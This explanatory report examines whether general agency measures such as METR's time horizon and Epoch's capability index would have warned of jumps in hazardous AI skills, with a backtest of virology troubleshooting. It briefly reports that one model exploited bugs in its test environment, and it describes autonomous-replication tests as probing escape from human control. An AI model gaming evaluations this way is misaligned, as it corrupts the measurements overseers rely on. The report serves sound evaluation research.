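# How early general measures of AI agency would have warned of past jumps in hazardous capabilities

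## Warning signals, hazard tests and the meaning of lead time

Governments, AI companies and outside researchers use hazard tests to check new AI models for skills that could contribute to serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or troubleshooting experiments with viruses. Experts have to write these tests, other experts have to take them for comparison, and the people who run them often keep the tasks secret to prevent misuse. General agentic indicators measure more broadly how well AI systems carry out multi-step tasks, whatever the subject. The best known is the time horizon, which is roughly the length of software task that a model can complete. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, introduced it in March 2025.

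Scores on several hazard tests have jumped since 2024. How many months of warning would an official have had before each jump by following only the general measures? The answer matters because safeguards and rules take months or years to prepare. If the general measures rise before hazard scores jump, officials could use one public chart to decide when to start preparing. Otherwise, someone has to keep testing each hazard directly.

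### How METR computes a time horizon

METR first measures how long people take to complete tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take about a second, and the longest take a skilled person a day or more. One of the easy tasks asks which of four files is a shell script. The researchers hired professionals with about five years of experience on average and collected more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean (an average taken on a logarithmic scale) of the times of those who succeeded.

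Next, each AI model attempts the same tasks, about eight times each, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. The researchers then fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, while $h$ and $\beta$ are two numbers that the researchers estimate separately for each model. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the general formula for the task length at which a model succeeds with any probability $p$:

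$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

A hypothetical model passes 80% of its attempts at 15-minute tasks, 50% at one-hour tasks and 20% at four-hour tasks. Its odds of success (passes divided by failures) are therefore 4, 1 and ¼. The odds fall by a factor of four each time the task gets four times longer, so $\beta$ is 1. The model's 50% time horizon is 60 minutes, where the curve passes through 50%. Substituting $p = 0.8$ into the second formula gives $1/0.8 - 1 = 0.25$, so the 80% horizon is 60 × 0.25 = 15 minutes. Real results never fit the curve this neatly, but the gap between the two horizons is about right. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

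The last step is to plot each model's horizon against its release date and fit an exponential trend. The best horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR later used a revised set of tasks and estimated a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023.

A two-hour horizon means that a model is expected to succeed at about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, not that it works for two hours or can do whatever a person can do in that time. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at around a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at around a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the job, so they are closer to those of a freelancer on the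 first day than to those of an employee working on familiar code.

The human task times are probably the weakest part of using the horizon as a warning. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 29% of the tasks as having no usable human times, so METR relied on an expert's estimate for those. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through to the results and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation, but that a systematic timing error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of seven months, a shift of that size would move the estimated date of crossing a threshold by more than eight months. A warning rule usually depends on knowing that the horizon has passed a given length, such as one hour, which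 is much less certain than how fast the horizon is doubling.

Equal multiples of the time horizon are also not equally hard to achieve. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI systems, which makes a rise from 3 to 30 minutes far easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models already solve most of the hardest tasks, so the test no longer distinguishes between them. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update added much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some models also cheat. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited bugs in the test environment, and its measured horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators treated those attempts.

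### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The main alternative is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for general ability from the research organisation Epoch AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built it to compare models that never took the same tests. They used a similar S-shaped curve, in which a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty. They estimated both from the scores alone, without human completion times. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks as inputs. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index measures general ability rather than agency because its inputs include science questions and competition mathematics as well as tasks in which a model operates a computer. A model can therefore gain points by knowing more or reasoning better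 without getting any better at completing long tasks. In practice, the index and METR's horizons have mostly risen together, and Ho and colleagues found that the index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of those horizons.

### Three hazard tests

In virology troubleshooting tests, a model gets a description of a laboratory experiment that has run into problems and has to say what to do about them. Evaluators compare its answers with those of human experts. The tests mostly measure practical knowledge, which a model can show in a single reply.

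Autonomous replication tests check whether a model could copy itself onto other computers and keep running there without human help. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests simplified versions of this task. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats replication as a skill a model would need in order to evade human control.

Offensive cyber tests measure whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Many are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must retrieve hidden text from a deliberately vulnerable system. Others simulate a larger environment that the model must navigate on its own. The Institute also rates its cyber tasks by the time a human expert would need, following METR's method, so part of this hazard is measured in the same unit as the general indicator.

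### Jumps, alarms and lead time

A hazard score can jump in two ways. In a crossing, the best model's score passes a fixed mark, such as the median expert's score. In a trend break, a score lands well above the earlier trend. A crossing may come at the end of a smooth climb, in which case extrapolating from earlier scores on the hazard test would have predicted it. Trend breaks can't be predicted this way, so a warning from outside the hazard test would be most useful for them.

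An alarm occurs when an indicator meets a warning rule fixed in advance. Lead time is the date of the jump minus the date of the alarm, so a negative value means the alarm came after the jump. Usable lead time starts later, on the first day someone could have seen the alarm in published data.

Take an invented rule: sound the alarm when the best 50% time horizon reaches one hour, and expect a jump within twelve months.

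| Date | Event | What it counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | A company releases model A, which has a horizon of 70 minutes | Alarm |
| 10 May | Evaluators publish the 70-minute figure | The alarm becomes readable |
| 1 September | A company releases model B, which passes the median expert on a hazard test | Crossing |

The lead time is six months, but the usable lead time is a little under four because of the delay before the measurement was published. Such delays are common. METR typically takes at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, may publish the result well after that, and publishes no time horizon for some prominent models.

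If model B had instead arrived on 1 April, the lead time would have been one month and the usable lead time minus 39 days. The alarm would still have come before the jump, but the official would have heard about it more than five weeks after the jump. If model B had arrived before any model reached a one-hour horizon, the result would have been a miss, meaning a jump with no alarm before it. If no jump had followed within the twelve months, the alarm would have been a false alarm. Because models arrive as separate releases, a single model can also set off the alarm and make the jump on the same day, for a lead time of zero.

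### Why general measures might move first

Models tend to fail at long tasks in similar ways, whatever the subject. Kwa and colleagues examined 31 failed runs by an early GPT-4 model and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model trained to reason at length. Twelve of the GPT-4 runs failed because the model kept repeating an action that had already failed, compared with two of the o1 runs. These counts aren't strictly comparable, since o1 was failing at harder tasks. The other failures came from bad planning, the wrong choice of tool, faulty reasoning or giving up too soon. Almost none of these problems are specific to software engineering. A model that keeps typing the same broken command will also fail to copy itself onto a server or get far into a network.

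According to the shared-bottleneck argument, progress on ordinary long tasks should show up before a hazard arrives, because both ordinary and hazardous tasks depend on planning, tool use and recovery from errors. But a shared bottleneck alone implies only that progress on the two is correlated. For the general measure to move first, the hazard test must also require more of the shared skill than the general test does.

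Often it plausibly does, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a hazardous task takes twenty steps and one slip ruins it. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time will almost never finish, and at 90% it finishes only about one time in eight. Someone watching the hazard test would see little happening. On five-step tasks, the same improvement lifts success from 17% to 59%. A general suite with tasks of every length picks up the progress early, while the hazard test stays near the floor until reliability is very high and then climbs fast. (At 99% per step, the twenty-step task succeeds 82% of the time.)

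If this picture is right, one can even estimate the warning. Let the alarm sound at horizon $a$, let the hazard require horizon $H$, and let the doubling time be $d$. Then:

$$\text{lead time} = d \times \log_2(H/a)$$

With an alarm at one hour, a hazard that needs four hours and a doubling time of seven months, the lead time is fourteen months. With the faster doubling time of 131 days, it is under nine months, so quicker progress shortens the warning even when the indicator works as hoped.

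### Why they might not

Some hazards may need very little agency. The UK AI Security Institute found that in late 2023 the most advanced models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a person an hour or more. At the beginning of 2024, models outperformed biology PhDs for the first time on the Institute's open-ended biology questions, which covered experiment design and laboratory technique as well as general knowledge. These questions are not a virology hazard test, but the results show that models can give expert-level answers while they are still poor agents. If a hazard depends mostly on knowledge, a warning based on hour-long software tasks will come after the hazard has appeared.

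Other hazards depend on a specialised skill that general tests barely cover. Epoch AI cautions that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. Cyber looks exposed to this problem. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works best where a computer can check the result, and Newsroom America reports that it has driven the gains in coding and mathematics. A computer can also check whether an exploit works, so a developer could train hard on that kind of task and produce a leap in hacking skill that barely raises a broad average. METR's time horizon captures some hacking skill because its task suite includes cybersecurity, but those tasks are only part of the suite.

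Much of the disagreement is about why AI models improve at so many things at once. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that a single dimension captures about half the variation in benchmark scores, and it sets out two explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives all the others, so a developer who improves it improves the rest too. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because developers invest in each of them. Models that score high on a second, weaker dimension tend to be relatively good at agentic tasks and relatively poor at vision and hard mathematics, and Anthropic's Claude models score highest on it. The paper presents this as weak evidence for the contingent world.

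Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds, so an official can't use the close fit between the ECI and the time horizon to predict whether the next hazard will appear in the expected order. In a contingent world, the correlation lasts only until some developer pushes one skill much harder than the others.

If shared bottlenecks matter most, a general measure of agency should work best as an early warning for replication, which is a long practical task much like those in METR's suite. It should work worst for virology troubleshooting, which requires so little agency. Cyber is harder to predict, because a general measure might give decent warning that models will pass a fixed level of hacking skill but no warning of a sudden break above the trend.

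## How to test a warning signal on past events without using hindsight

Forecasters would check these expectations with a backtest, in which they apply a warning rule to past data and count how often it would have worked. Backtests are hard to do well because whoever runs them already knows which models mattered, which thresholds they passed and what the corrected data look like. A careless backtest nearly always makes the rule look better than it is.

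### Which date to use

A jump on a hazard test has three dates: when a company released the first model that could make it, when evaluators first measured it, and when they published the result. These dates can be far apart. For example, the main virology test came out in 2025, but models from 2024 could already outscore experts on it.

The measurement behind an alarm can also be published weeks after the model's release. METR published the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November 2025, the day OpenAI released the model. Google had released Gemini 3 Pro one day earlier, but METR didn't add that model's horizon to its chart until 3 February 2026, eleven weeks after its release.

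Mixing release dates with publication dates can make the lead look long even when there was none. Suppose a company releases model A on 1 February, and on 1 April evaluators publish a horizon for it that is long enough to set off the alarm. Another company releases model B on 1 May, and on 1 October evaluators report that it beats the median expert on a hazard test. The lead from release to release is three months. The usable lead time, from the publication of model A's horizon to the release of model B, is one month. Counting from the release of model A to the report on model B gives eight months, which is not a meaningful measure of the lead. This mistake is easy to make because METR plots horizons by release date, while news stories date hazard results by publication.

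Even the lead time measured from one release to the next can be wrong. If nobody ran the hazard test on model A, which triggered the warning, it might also have passed, and the true lead would be zero. Where evaluators skipped some models, the evidence only places the jump between the release of the last model known to fail and the release of the first one known to pass.

### Why evaluators notice jumps late

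Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a mathematical model of the gap between a jump and its detection. They put all dangers on a single scale of severity. The true level of the best AI system is $y_t$, which rises over time, and $y^*$ is the level that officials worry about. The sensitivity $r(u)$ describes how good the available tests are at catching an ability of level $u$. The chance that evaluators have still not noticed the crossing is then:

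$$P(\text{unnoticed}) = \exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

In the simplest case, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and AI systems climb one unit per time step. With a sensitivity of 0.5 everywhere, the chance of never noticing the crossing is $e^{-0.5 \times 5}$, or about 8%, and evaluators who do notice are 1.5 steps late on average. Quadrupling the sensitivity cuts the average delay to half a step.

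Now suppose the evaluators run out of money for hard tests, so sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6. The exponent becomes $0.5 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 4 = 0.9$, and the chance of missing the crossing rises to about 40%. The average delay falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27, because the slow detections have become misses and are no longer counted in the average. The same thing can happen with lead times, so an average lead time means little without the number of misses.

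Putting every test above the threshold doesn't help much either. Bova and colleagues found that this adds about one step to the delay and leaves evaluators with a poor idea of where AI systems stand before they cross it. The model is simplified, since it allows no false positives and places hazards on a single scale, which real hazards don't fit.

*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) later simulated how the way evaluators summarise their results affects when they notice that AI has crossed a capability threshold. In the simulation, AI ability doubles every seven months, and evaluators want to know when the time horizon passes about two weeks. A task that takes a human twice as long costs roughly twice as much to run, so evaluators on a tight budget drop the hardest tasks first. Evaluators who fitted METR's S-shaped curve still noticed the crossing on time, but those who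 used a weighted pass rate noticed it late, and the smaller their budget, the more likely they were to miss it entirely.

This is evidence for time horizons, but it is weaker than it seems because the simulated AI systems follow exactly the kind of curve that the evaluators fit, and real systems follow it less closely.

### Data vintages

Economists have long known that revised data can make an indicator look much more accurate than it was. The US composite leading index combines several economic series into one number that is meant to turn before the economy does. It appeared to predict well in studies that used the final, corrected figures. In 1991 Francis Diebold and Glenn Rudebusch tested it again using only the figures forecasters had at each date, and it was substantially worse at predicting industrial production, partly because officials had changed the series in the index over the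 years in light of past recessions.

METR's data have a similar history. In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks to its suite, removed 15 and updated 53, which cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Any expected lead calculated from the doubling time shrinks by the same fifth. The horizons of individual models moved too:

| Model | Original horizon (minutes) | Revised horizon (minutes) |
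|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

If a rule sounds the alarm at two hours, GPT-5 triggers it in August 2025 in the original data, but o3 triggers it in April in the revised data. A backtest on the revised data therefore gains sixteen weeks of warning that nobody could have had, because METR published o3's revised figure of 121 minutes nine months after the model came out.

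On 3 March 2026, METR corrected its fitting procedure by removing a penalty on steep curves. The penalty had made every curve slightly too shallow and inflated the time horizons of the strongest models. The correction lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). At a doubling time of 131 days, a 20% reduction equals about six weeks of growth.

Other defensible choices would change the figures further. When METR left out the public tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, a drop equal to roughly three months of progress. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that a few optimisation problems at which the model excels explain most of the gap. The latest update, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), dates from 20 November 2026, so a backtest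 of an earlier event should not use its figures to determine when an alarm would have been raised.

Dated forecasts help to reconstruct what people could have known at the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a forecast from 14 January, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. By 5 March it was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

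### Thresholds and windows

Someone who picks the alarm level after seeing the data can get almost any lead. Imagine that a model passed the median expert on some hazard test on 1 November 2025. With METR's original horizons and the models' release dates, four alarm levels give four quite different results:

| Alarm level | First model to reach it | Release date | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 250 days |
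| 60 minutes | o3 | 16 April 2025 | 199 days |
| 100 minutes | Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 115 days |
| 120 minutes | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 86 days |

All of these levels are defensible. An advocate of time horizons could choose 50 minutes and report more than eight months of warning, while a sceptic could choose two hours and report less than three months. Lower levels would give even more warning, but the alarms would come so early that nobody would act on them.

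The window for a jump to follow an alarm also has to be short enough for a useless alarm to fail. If hazard jumps arrive at random, once a year on average, a twelve-month window contains at least one jump 63% of the time, and a two-year window 86% of the time. With either window, an alarm raised on a random date would look right more often than not.

A rule also has to specify how certain the measurement must be. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. An alarm set at four hours would go off if the rule used the central estimate, but not if it used the lower end of the interval. The uncertainty is partly due to how few tasks lie near the levels that matter. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks of one to four hours in the original suite, the range in which the best models of 2025 were improving.

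Nobody can fix a rule in advance for events that have already happened. The closest substitute is a level that someone published before the event for other reasons. If no such level exists, an analyst can report the lead time for every reasonable level, as in the table, and trust only conclusions that hold across most of them.

### The calendar baseline

Time horizons have risen since 2019, and so have most hazard scores. Two rising series will appear to predict each other even if they are unrelated. Clive Granger and Paul Newbold demonstrated the problem in 1974 with random walks, series in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. They ran the standard statistical test for a relationship on pairs of unrelated walks. The test should have given a false positive about 5% of the time, but it gave one in about three quarters of cases.

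An indicator therefore has to beat a calendar baseline, a forecast that uses only the date and the hazard test's own past trend. The useful test is whether an above-trend horizon comes before an above-trend hazard score.

Here is an invented example with two hazard tests. Each row pairs a horizon with hazard scores from the following half-year. The trends, in brackets, come from earlier years.

| Half-year | Horizon in minutes (trend) | Test A, next half-year (trend) | Test B, next half-year (trend) |
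|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5 (15) | 22% (20%) | 22% (20%) |
| 2 | 33 (30) | 37% (35%) | 33% (35%) |
| 3 | 54 (60) | 48% (50%) | 52% (50%) |
| 4 | 108 (120) | 63% (65%) | 63% (65%) |

The horizon's deviations from trend match those of test A but not test B, although the logarithm of the horizon correlates almost perfectly with both (1.00 for test A and 0.98 for test B) and would look like a good indicator for both on a chart. Test A lands above its trend after each above-trend horizon and below it after each below-trend one. Test B does so in only two of four cases, which is no better than chance.

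The same difference appears in the forecasts. The calendar baseline misses by two points every time on both tests. A forecaster who adds two points after a long horizon and subtracts two after a short one gets test A exactly right. On test B the errors are 0, 4, 4 and 0, which average two points again, so the horizon has added nothing. (Four rows are far too few to rule out luck, even for test A.)

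The choice of trend can also introduce hindsight. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically and 135 days in 2025. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes, the slower rate predicts about 96 minutes by the release of GPT-5, and the faster rate about 130. GPT-5 was originally measured at 138 minutes, which is 43% above the first prediction and 6% above the second. But the 135-day estimate was published two weeks after GPT-5 came out and presumably includes it, so only the slower trend would have been available beforehand.

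The calendar baseline works only when a hazard test has past results to extrapolate from. When the test is new, a general measure might be useful simply because nothing else exists. That is a much weaker claim than saying the measure gives advance notice of surprises.

### Keeping the test the same

Evaluators rarely test two models under identical conditions. They change the tasks, the tools a model can use, the software that runs the test, and the token budget (how much text a model may process per attempt). Any of these changes can make scores jump even if the newer model is no more capable.

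Suppose an old model scores 30% with a small token budget and a new model scores 60% with a large one. If the old model scores 50% when rerun with the large budget, 20 of the 30 points gained came from the budget. Without the rerun, a backtest would wrongly count the full gain as a trend break that the general indicator missed.

The software used to run the tests can affect the results. METR ran the same models on the same original tasks in its old system, Vivaria, and in Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. Between o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the time horizon rose 30% in Vivaria, from 94 to 122 minutes, but more than doubled in Inspect, from 78 to 164 minutes. Much of that difference is probably noise, since the confidence intervals are wide and three models scored nearly the same in both systems on the newer tasks. Still, METR found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better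 in Vivaria, perhaps because its prompts and tools suited them.

The remedy is to rerun old models on new tests, but only while someone still has access to those models. METR re-estimated 14 of 33 models for its January revision. Some of the rest were no longer publicly available, some needed extensive changes to their tools, and others had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. METR kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

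Reruns can also mislead because an old model with modern tools may pass a test that nobody could have got it to pass when it was new. The result helps to date the ability, but it can't count as an earlier warning, because no official had that measurement at the time.

### Does agreement between the two general measures count for much?

The ECI and the time horizon agree closely, but they may not be independent evidence because they may share the same faults. Both come from fitting S-shaped curves to test results, and both combine older, easier tests with newer, harder ones.

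Suppose AI systems improve at a steady pace, but each year of progress adds 10 percentage points on older tests and 20 on newer ones, because the newer tests separate models more sharply. To an analyst who joins the two sets of scores and treats their points as equal, progress will seem to double in speed when the tests change. Progress on both general measures seemed to accelerate in 2024. Companies introduced models trained to reason at length at about that time, but researchers also wrote many new tests of reasoning, coding and mathematics, so some of the acceleration could come from the tests.

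In one experiment, METR edited the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though a better record should give a longer horizon. The occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve and moved its 50% point towards longer tasks. Evidently one curve doesn't describe short and long tasks equally well.

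The ECI is less exposed to this problem because its fit allows some benchmarks to separate models more sharply than others, though it still assumes that they all follow the same basic shape. The agreement between the ECI and METR's measure does rule out some errors. ErnestScribbler points out that METR's doubling time could be off if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, and the available data can't show whether they did. The ECI uses no human times, so this bias can't explain why the ECI has also risen.

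The safest way to backtest the two measures is to count their alarms before the same jump as one hit. Comparing models released in the same month is a better way to check whether the measures agree, because a change in the tests that makes all new models look better can't explain why one model stands out on both.

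## Virology troubleshooting, 2024 to 2025: models passed experts before agents improved

The earliest documented jump was in virology troubleshooting. As expected, a measure of agency would have been a poor warning of it, because the first model to beat a typical virologist came out about a year before any model had a one-hour time horizon.

### How SecureBio built the test

Most of the evidence comes from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the pandemic-prevention organisation SecureBio published with the Center for AI Safety in late April 2025. Many biology benchmarks test textbook facts. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, VCT questions, many of which include an image, test practical knowledge that virologists learn from colleagues and rarely write down.

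Sixty-eight virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Each had done at least a year of graduate-level research, and the average was just under six years. Other experts then reviewed and edited the questions double-blind. SecureBio removed every question that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only. The test omits general molecular biology and a small amount of virology that SecureBio judged too hazardous.

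To get a human baseline, SecureBio asked expert virologists questions about the methods they had named as their specialities. Even with internet access, they averaged 22.1%.

The scoring probably explains part of that low figure. In SecureBio's multiple-response format, an answer is correct only if it picks out all the right statements. On a question with five statements, a virologist who judges each one correctly 74% of the time would get all five right only 22% of the time. A model that judges each one correctly 85% of the time would score 44%, so a modest advantage in knowledge can double the score.

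SecureBio offers another explanation. Each answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and individual experts were worse at predicting that consensus than SecureBio had expected. Models are good at it because they have read so much of what virologists write. If that is right, a model that beats a virologist on the VCT is better at predicting what a group of virologists would advise. That is useful to someone stuck in a laboratory, but it doesn't mean the model is a better experimenter. SecureBio also found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key, and the key may not always be right.

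### Scores from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. It scored 43.8% on the whole test and outscored 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. SecureBio had also tested older models. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% and outscored 75% of the virologists. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, outscored the median virologist.

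Models passed experts about 14 months before the test was public, and before SecureBio had finished collecting questions for it, since SecureBio was still recruiting virologists at a conference in mid-2024. No official could have seen this jump when it happened, because nobody could measure it yet.

Scores have kept rising. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 48% in November 2025, according to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat every virologist who had taken the test, something Gemini 3.1 Pro had been the first model to do. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% in June, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes across its biology benchmarks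 and no step change.

The best score has risen more slowly since o3's release. It rose ten points in the six months before the release, then took fourteen months to rise another ten. Disputed answer keys might explain some of the slowdown, if the highest achievable score is well below 100%.

Scores from different reports may also not be comparable. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a VCT of 279 questions, 172 of which need images, and gives an expert score of 21.1% on the text-only questions.

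### The UK AI Security Institute's dates

The UK AI Security Institute runs its own private tests with its own expert baselines, and its dates partly agree with SecureBio's. Models passed biology PhDs on the institute's open-ended questions at the beginning of 2024, then first beat experts at troubleshooting experiments from text in mid-2024 and from images in mid-2025.

Gemini 1.5 Pro passed the median virologist on the VCT about 16 months before any model passed the experts on the Institute's image tasks. This gap looks odd because two thirds of VCT questions include an image.

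The difference probably comes from the questions. UK AI Security Institute researchers based theirs on the problems a novice would have when following a protocol, such as recognising contamination or reading an instrument. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on the three tasks. VCT uses questions that are difficult even for specialists, who averaged 22.1%. A model can overtake people much sooner on questions that people mostly get wrong. There is therefore no single date when models passed virology experts, and any lead time depends on which comparison an analyst picks.

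### How much warning the time horizon gave

One possible rule would sound an alarm when the best 50% time horizon reaches one hour. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes. The model falls just short of the threshold in METR's original data, at 56 minutes, and just meets it in METR's revision (2026), which came too late to serve as a warning. On the data available at the time, o3 would have triggered the alarm. An official might instead have rounded 56 minutes up to an hour and counted Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2025.

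A 30-minute threshold would have triggered a warning earlier. In the original data, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is right at the threshold. In the revised data, it drops to 20 minutes, so o1 triggers the warning in December instead.

The table gives the approximate lead, in months, from the alarm model's release to that of the first model known to reach each mark. The models in the Institute's tests are unnamed, so the table uses the middle of the year as their release date.

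| Mark | Date reached | One-hour rule, strict (o3) | One-hour rule, rounded (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 30-minute rule (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median virologist, VCT | February 2024 | −14 | −12 | −8 |
| Experts, text troubleshooting | Mid-2024 | −9 | −8 | −4 |
| Top team of virologists, VCT | April 2025 | 0 | +2 | +6 |
| Experts, image troubleshooting | Mid-2025 | +2 | +4 | +8 |
| Every virologist tested, VCT | Early 2026 | +10 | +12 | +16 |

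Every version of the rule misses for the median virologist. The leads are positive only for harder marks, which models reached later. The bottom row shows a ten-month lead, but by then models had been ahead of the median virologist for two years. The hit on image troubleshooting may well be a coincidence too, because reading a photograph of a petri dish has little to do with completing long software tasks.

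The usable leads are worse. METR announced the time horizon on 19 March 2025 and published figures for models going back to 2019 all at once. Nobody could have seen an alarm dated October 2024 until March 2025, so lowering the rule from an hour to 30 minutes adds no usable warning. The usable lead on the median virologist, counted from that announcement, is minus 13 months.

An official who rounded up METR's figure would have had about a month's notice, counting from METR's announcement to SecureBio's publication of the VCT. Under the strict rule, the notice would have been about a week, because METR dates its o3 measurement to 16 April. Counting from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives almost two months, but that mixes a release date with a publication date. All of these figures measure notice before the VCT was published, and by then the models themselves had been available for more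 than a year.

The rule still misses this jump after allowing for measurement error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of 56 minutes has a 95% interval from 28 to 94 minutes, and METR says that errors of a factor of two in either direction are common. An error that large would move the alarm by about seven months. For the rule to have succeeded, however, some model would have needed a one-hour horizon before February 2024. The best measured model from before then, the November 2023 version of GPT-4, had a horizon of 8.5 minutes, and the top of its interval was 16 minutes.

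A much lower alarm level could have worked in theory. GPT-4's first version had a horizon of 5.4 minutes in the original data, so a five-minute alarm would have gone off in March 2023, eleven months early. In the revised data, the same model's horizon is only 3.5 minutes. The first model to pass five minutes is GPT-4o in May 2024, so the alarm would have been three months late. It's also hard to see why anyone would have chosen five minutes, since Kwa and colleagues put the easiest meaningful step of a real software project at about ten minutes.

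### What experts expected

Officials without a reliable indicator would probably have asked experts, and the experts were much further out.

Between December 2024 and February 2025, according to a TIME story carried by Wish Pittsburgh, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. According to the institute's paper, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the specialists included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at biosecurity think tanks. Most had doctorates, and 27 of the 46 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

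The survey asked experts to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI reached various capabilities, including matching the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched that team. The median respondent expected AI to do so after 2030, according to the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*.

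The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio then collected scores from teams of virologists and found that o3 had already reached the threshold in April 2025. That was two to four months after the respondents answered and more than five years before their median date.

This forecast was very wrong, but it may not be strong evidence that people are bad at predicting AI progress. When the survey began, Gemini 1.5 Pro had been out for ten months and o1 was new. TakeOverBench lists o1's VCT score as 35%, well above the average virologist's. No VCT scores had been published, so respondents had to guess both what existing models could do and how fast new ones would improve. They could have had a sensible view of the trend and still missed by years because they misjudged the existing models.

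If that was the main problem, showing forecasters the current scores would have helped more than giving them a time horizon. SecureBio now publishes its results on a public dashboard, so the next survey can at least start from current scores. Experts don't always forecast too low, either. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that most people overestimated how well novices would do in a laboratory trial.

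### Why agency was the wrong signal

The first models to outperform virologists at troubleshooting were poor agents. METR gives no time horizon for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but in the original data, none of the models it measured that were released before June 2024 had a horizon as long as ten minutes. So a model could give better troubleshooting advice than a typical specialist while failing at most software tasks that would take a person 15 minutes.

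The shared-bottleneck argument doesn't apply to VCT questions, because a model answering one just reads a description and replies. It issues no commands, so it can't get stuck repeating a failed one.

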